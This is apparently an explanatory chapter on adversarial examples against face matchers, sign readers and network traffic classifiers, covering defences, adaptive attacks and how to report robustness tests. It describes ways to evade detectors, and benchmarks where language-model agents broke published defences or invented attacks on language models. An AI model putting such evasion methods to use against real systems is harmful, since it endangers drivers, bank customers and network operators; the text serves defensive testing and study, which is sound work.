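The "well-known cases" in the introduction by Vassilev and colleagues include vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes and stop signs that software misread as speed limit signs. The stop sign cases match the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, in which no vehicle responded to the sign.

Making a car swerve would normally take an attack on its lane-keeping software rather than a misread sign. Gupta and Passerone describe one such attack, in which patterns resembling dirt on the road shifted the detected lane to the left and the vehicle steered left. Where Vassilev and colleagues mention swerving vehicles, they don't say whether the vehicles were on public roads, on test tracks or in simulators, and they mention no collision. Their statement is therefore a reason to test lane-keeping software, but not evidence that an adversarial example has caused a crash.

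None of the sign experiments described above led to a crash on a public road, and none of the papers reports that an attacker has caused one. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the researchers were studying attacks and did not investigate collisions. Adversarial stickers can look like ordinary vandalism, so police at a crash would have little reason to examine them. An attacker who used a small infrared display held on by magnets could also remove it before the police arrived.

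The car's camera recordings would be the best evidence. As with a recorded network intrusion, an investigator could run them through the software with and without the suspicious change, here the pattern on the sign. If the error disappeared when the pattern was removed, that wouldn't prove that anyone had designed the pattern to cause it, since ordinary graffiti can also confuse a detector.

Deaths from ordinary failures, by contrast, are well documented. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They cite both to show how hard it is to build reliable vision systems, and attribute neither to an attacker. According to their 2026 survey, detecting pedestrians and cyclists remains a significant challenge, and bad weather and partly hidden objects still trouble detectors.

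Snow, dirt and ordinary graffiti on signs affect every automated car, whereas a sign altered with adversarial stickers affects only the cars that pass it. A manufacturer can test for both by driving its cars past signs of each kind. If ordinary graffiti makes the cars miss a sign as often as the stickers do, the manufacturer has a reliability problem that it needs to fix even if nobody attacks its cars.

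## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

A defender can try to stop altered inputs from fooling the model, or stop a fooled model from causing harm. It usually makes sense to start with the second, because a limit on login attempts or a map of road signs works without retraining the model and can help even against perturbations nobody has invented yet.

### Measures around the model

| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it helps little | Main cost |
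|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Logins by face, voice or fingerprint | Road signs, which every passing car reads afresh | Lockouts |
| Second factor | Logins, access to servers | Watchlists, road signs | Lost keys, support calls |
| Independent sensor or data source | Vehicles | Remote selfie checks, where the applicant controls the camera | Hardware, conflicting readings |
| Human review | Enrolment, intrusion alarms | Decisions a moving car makes in a second | Staff time, delay |
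| Safe fallback | Faces, packets and signs | Anywhere the fallback is easier to attack | Upkeep of a second route |

A limit on attempts rarely locks out honest users. If a matcher wrongly rejects 3% of genuine attempts and these errors are independent, a limit of five attempts would lock out about one genuine login in 41 million, and a limit of three about one in 37,000. In practice, someone with a bandaged face may fail every time, so an operator should count real lockouts before tightening the limit. Limits also deprive attackers of feedback, which matters against methods that need hundreds of queries. They do much less against an example prepared on a surrogate model, which may work the first time.

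An intrusion detection system that only alerts its staff also gives attackers little feedback, but the suspicious flow continues in the meantime.

Requiring a second factor can make a successful attack much less likely. In the earlier bank example, each attempt had a 0.6% chance of leading to an account takeover. If the bank also required a key stored on the customer's phone, and one attacker in 50 could use that phone, the chance would fall to 0.012%. The key would not reduce the chance for a relative who can use the phone.

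When two sources fail independently, how often a car misses a sign depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign from the camera on 30% of approaches, and the map lacks the sign in 20% of cases (both numbers are invented). A car that stops when either source reports a sign misses it 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). A car that stops only when both do misses it 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), but is harder to fool with a false sign. A manufacturer could use the first rule for stop signs and the second for a sudden 5 km/h limit.

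These sums assume that one attack can't affect both sources. *MMCert* (2024) describes an attacker who alters a camera image and a lidar depth image together. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues report evidence that some models that combine several kinds of input resist attacks better, but others fail when an attacker alters every input at once.

Human reviewers usually receive the cases with low confidence scores. If 3% of 100,000 selfies fall into this group and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes 100 hours. Adversarial examples can also cause errors with high confidence scores, so reviewers should check a random sample of high-confidence decisions too.

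The fallback needs testing as carefully as the model. If a help desk resets accounts for 5% of callers who lie about their identity, an attacker with a 0.6% chance of passing the face check will fail it deliberately and phone the help desk. When a car's model is uncertain, slowing gradually is safer than braking hard.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the model to give the correct label to altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

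minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging perturbation within the permitted set S. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights θ so that even this perturbation does little harm. The average runs over the training data. In practice, a developer repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
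2. Attack each one with several steps of projected gradient descent on the current model.
3. Compute the loss on the altered examples, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Training has to rerun the attack for each batch because the model has changed since the last one. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The finished model runs at normal speed, which suits phones and cars.

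Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, measured the loss of accuracy in a network that recognised ten people. (This is a different Wu from the one behind NetGuise.) They trained with a small limit on the change to each pixel, then doubled that limit in stages. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack, with limits in brightness levels out of 255.

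| Limit in training | No attack | Attack limit 8 | Attack limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 69.4% | 9.6% |
| 16 | 90.6% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 63.8% | 43.6% |

Training with a limit of 8 lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points and raised accuracy under the matching attack from zero to 69.4%. Protecting against larger changes lowered ordinary accuracy much more. A bank that lost 18 points of accuracy would have to turn away many customers or loosen its threshold.

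Models built with later methods still fail on many images under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, used ten models from a public ranking for CIFAR10, the set of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues used. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, the models' accuracy ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%, so even the best failed on about three images in ten.

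Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. Kilany and Mahfouz note that hardened face matchers remain vulnerable to other attack methods. For traffic classifiers, the training examples should be flows that a sender could produce, as in PANTS.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common label. For a face matcher, the labels could be "accept" and "reject".

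Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. As the course site ApX Machine Learning explains, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the winning label, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If p is 0.6, R falls to 0.06, and if p is 0.5 or below, there is no guarantee.

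The software has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 0.69. More noise increases σ but makes the model less accurate, so p may fall. The guarantee covers only the label's stability, so it can hold for a wrong label.

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each test image. A bank could perhaps run its model 1,000 times for an occasional high-value payment. A car that processes 30 frames a second would need 30,000 model runs a second, and a busy network would need 1,000 runs for every flow.

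### Worn patches and padded packets

A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 doesn't cover adversarial glasses, because they change the image far more than that. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 0.58 changes each value by 0.0015, less than half a brightness level. Glasses that cover 6.5% of the image affect about 9,800 values. If each changes by 0.5, the perturbation has a length of 0.5 × √9,800, or about 49, which is 85 times the guaranteed radius.

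Wu and colleagues found the same gap in practice. A perturbation of length 3 spread over the image reduced their unprotected face network's accuracy to 3.2%, but with smoothing at σ = 1 the accuracy was 83.0%. Against digital versions of the eyeglass frames, accuracy with smoothing was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak. The best adversarially trained network scored under 40% against strong versions of the eyeglass attack, and it recognised fewer than 70% of ordinary photographs. On 40 images of stop signs with adversarial stickers, accuracy was slightly above 60% with smoothing and under 50% with adversarial training.

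Their solution was to train the network on images with patches added. For each training image, they slid a plain grey rectangle across the picture to find the position that most increased the loss, then used projected gradient descent to choose the colours inside it. The network learned to ignore such patches, and its accuracy on the stickered stop signs rose above 90%. Without an attack, its accuracy across all sign types fell from 98.7% to about 95%. The method also worked much better against the glasses than the other defences did, although the training patches were rectangular.

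This is the most suitable model defence for worn patches and stickers, but all the tests used digital images. It also assumes that the attacker changes one limited area, so it offers no assurance against face paint, a projector or infrared light.

Inserted packets cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier reads the sizes of a flow's first three packets, here 120, 600 and 300 bytes. If the sender inserts a 60-byte dummy packet at the front, the classifier reads 60, 120 and 600. The sender added only 60 bytes, but the Euclidean length of the change is √(60² + 480² + 300²), or about 569. A guarantee based on that length would need a very large radius to cover even one dummy packet.

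Delattre, Wu and colleagues explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) that existing guarantees treat continuous changes, such as added delay, separately from discrete ones, such as inserted packets, so they don't cover an attacker who combines the two. CertTA, Yan and colleagues' method, creates its noisy copies using the changes a sender would make, including padding, delays and dummy packets. It gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods on six traffic classifiers and two datasets. An operator still has to check whether the guaranteed amount of padding and delay exceeds what a determined sender would accept.

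### Cleaning and detecting altered inputs

Input cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model. Simple versions blur or compress an image. Newer ones add noise to drown out the perturbation and then use a diffusion model to restore a realistic picture. The developer doesn't have to retrain the matcher, but cleaning takes extra computation and may erase details that distinguish one person from another. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that clean only the images a detector has flagged, to avoid rejecting too many genuine users.

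Cleaning the input works better against faint changes to injected images than against worn patterns, because an attacker can design a pattern of large coloured areas to survive blurring. A physical filter can work very well when the defender knows the attack, as the infrared filter did against the attack by Kühr and colleagues. On a network, software could round packet sizes and times before classification, but this would also discard information that the classifier needs.

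A detector of altered inputs is a second model that labels each input as genuine or adversarial. Like a liveness check, it wrongly rejects some genuine users. It also leaves the system without an answer for the inputs it flags. A bank can send those customers to another check, and an analyst can examine a flagged network flow. A car approaching a sign must act within a second or two, so a detector is useful there only with a good fallback.

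Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. In one earlier study, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

### Why published defences fell

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Many developers tested their defences only with standard attacks, which can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

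Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Values of 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The defence appears to stop projected gradient descent, which has no direction to follow. An adaptive attacker applies the rounding when running the model but ignores it when computing the gradient. This approximate gradient often points in a useful direction. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, and they say that such a defence has obfuscated gradients.

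Other defences need other changes. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If it includes a detector with a suspicion score D, the attacker includes that score in the objective:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ) over all δ in S

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. An attack that ignores D may fool the classifier but still trigger the detector every time, which makes the defence look better than it is.

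*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 of them in one study. Carlini reported in 2024 that fixing a single line of code broke Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs its inputs (paper listed in Gwern.net's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*). According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the most effective way to attack most image defences was for a person to write and run an attack program for the specific defence.

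Standard tools are still a useful minimum. AutoAttack runs several attacks without the tester having to choose settings, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard for RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. But *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on input cleaning, cites three studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because of obfuscated gradients. A tester should be suspicious if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well.

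### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time for each defence. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do the work instead. They collected 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. An attack succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy by more than half.

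General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences from papers. The researchers then built an agent that worked through four stages: run the defended model, make it possible to compute gradients, try the one-step fast gradient sign method, and extend that attack to many steps. Using this agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24 exercises and 11 of the 51 defences from papers. Of those 51, it got 31 running and obtained gradients for 22; the one-step attack worked on 13 and the multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, largely because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

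So outdated code stopped these agents more often than good security did. That should give operators little comfort, because the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a success in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences from papers, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of those defences and 87% of the exercises. Agents have improved since then, so these rates are best treated as a minimum. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper recommends that developers treat this kind of automated search as the least that a defence must withstand. Its attacks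 targeted language models rather than image classifiers, but the recommendation applies more widely.

### A defence for Internet of Things traffic

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, combine adversarial training on perturbations that obey protocol rules with a step that rejects flows unlike normal device traffic. They report that this defence cut the attack success rate to 11.2% for attacks meant to cause any error and 7.9% for attacks meant to produce a particular label.

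Other results in the same paper are much worse. At the largest perturbation limit, ε = 0.10, attacks that aim to cause any error succeed 28.3% of the time in one table, and attacks that disguise malicious traffic as benign succeed 14.3% of the time in another. The undefended model's results differ even more. At the same limit, one model's accuracy falls from 95.1% to 29.4% in one test, while a transformer's falls from 95.3% to only 75.1% in another, so the second test probably used a weaker attack. The lower success rates might include the rejection step, but that wouldn't explain why an undefended model also did so much better.

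Li and Zhang tested against an attacker that was only partly adaptive. It used ten steps of projected gradient descent with the classifier's own gradients, under the same protocol rules as in training. They describe no attack designed to get past the rejection step. A fully adaptive attacker would add the rejection score to the objective, and might make changes that the training rules left out.

The limits were also narrow. Li and Zhang rescaled most features so that one unit equals one standard deviation. ε probably applies to these rescaled values, in which case the attacker could shift each of them by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. If average packet size had a standard deviation of 300 bytes, the attacker could change it by at most 30 bytes, far less than a sender could add by padding. The tests also altered features rather than packets.

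The rejection step caught 92.1% of adversarial flows but also rejected 3.8% of benign ones. On the earlier example network, with a million flows a day and 100 malicious ones, it would reject about 38,000 harmless flows to catch at most 92 malicious ones. The reported speed also needs checking, because Li and Zhang give a delay of 21.4 milliseconds per flow and a capacity of 650 flows a second, which is possible only if the device processes about 14 flows at once.

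An operator considering this defence should use the 28.3% figure rather than 11.2%, and treat it as a minimum until someone has attacked the classifier and the rejection step together.

### The test report

A useful report lets the reader work out what the result covers. The invented example below is for a bank that lets customers log in with their faces.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Impersonation of a chosen customer with printed glasses; attacker has photographs of the victim and a surrogate model |
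| System tested | App and model versions, phone models, the bank's own threshold, liveness check on, five attempts |
| Adaptation | Testers knew how the defence worked and redesigned the glasses after each failed session |
| Effort | Two engineers for ten days, 400 queries to a test copy |
| Success against the matcher alone | 21 of 60 attackers |
| Success against the whole system | 2 of 60 attackers within five attempts: 3.3%, interval 0.4% to 11.5% |
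| Control | 0 of 60 with plain glasses |
| Cost to genuine users | 3 of 300 logins rejected: 1%, interval 0.2% to 2.9% |

Comparing an attack's success rate against the whole system with its rate against the matcher alone shows how much the bank depends on its other checks, and how much worse things would get if one of them failed.

The 95% intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the results. They matter most when a test finds no successes. Zero successes in 30 independent trials are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without a success is 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a success, and these should involve many different attackers and victims.

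Small tests are also poor at comparing defences. Three successes in 30 trials give an interval of 2% to 27%, and six give 8% to 39%. These intervals overlap so much that a vendor who claims to have halved the success rate may not have reduced it at all.

The report should also cover a range of attack strengths. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that robustness is a curve over perturbation sizes, not a single number. In the face recognition table above, the network trained with a limit of 16 did best against attacks with a limit of 8, but the one trained with a limit of 32 did best against attacks with a limit of 16. The tester can vary the area that glasses cover, the padding and delay permitted for packets, and, for signs, the size of the sticker and the distance and speed of the car.

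Finally, the report should state when the results expire. The bank should repeat the test after any change to the model, the threshold, the liveness check, the attempt limit or the supported phones, and after someone publishes an attack that the threat model left out. A car manufacturer should repeat its test when it changes a camera or how the car stores the signs it has detected, and a network operator whenever it retrains the classifier. Testers can reuse the old glasses, stickers and recorded flows for a quick first check, but they also need to design new attacks against the changed system, because a model retrained on the old examples may have learned to recognise only those.
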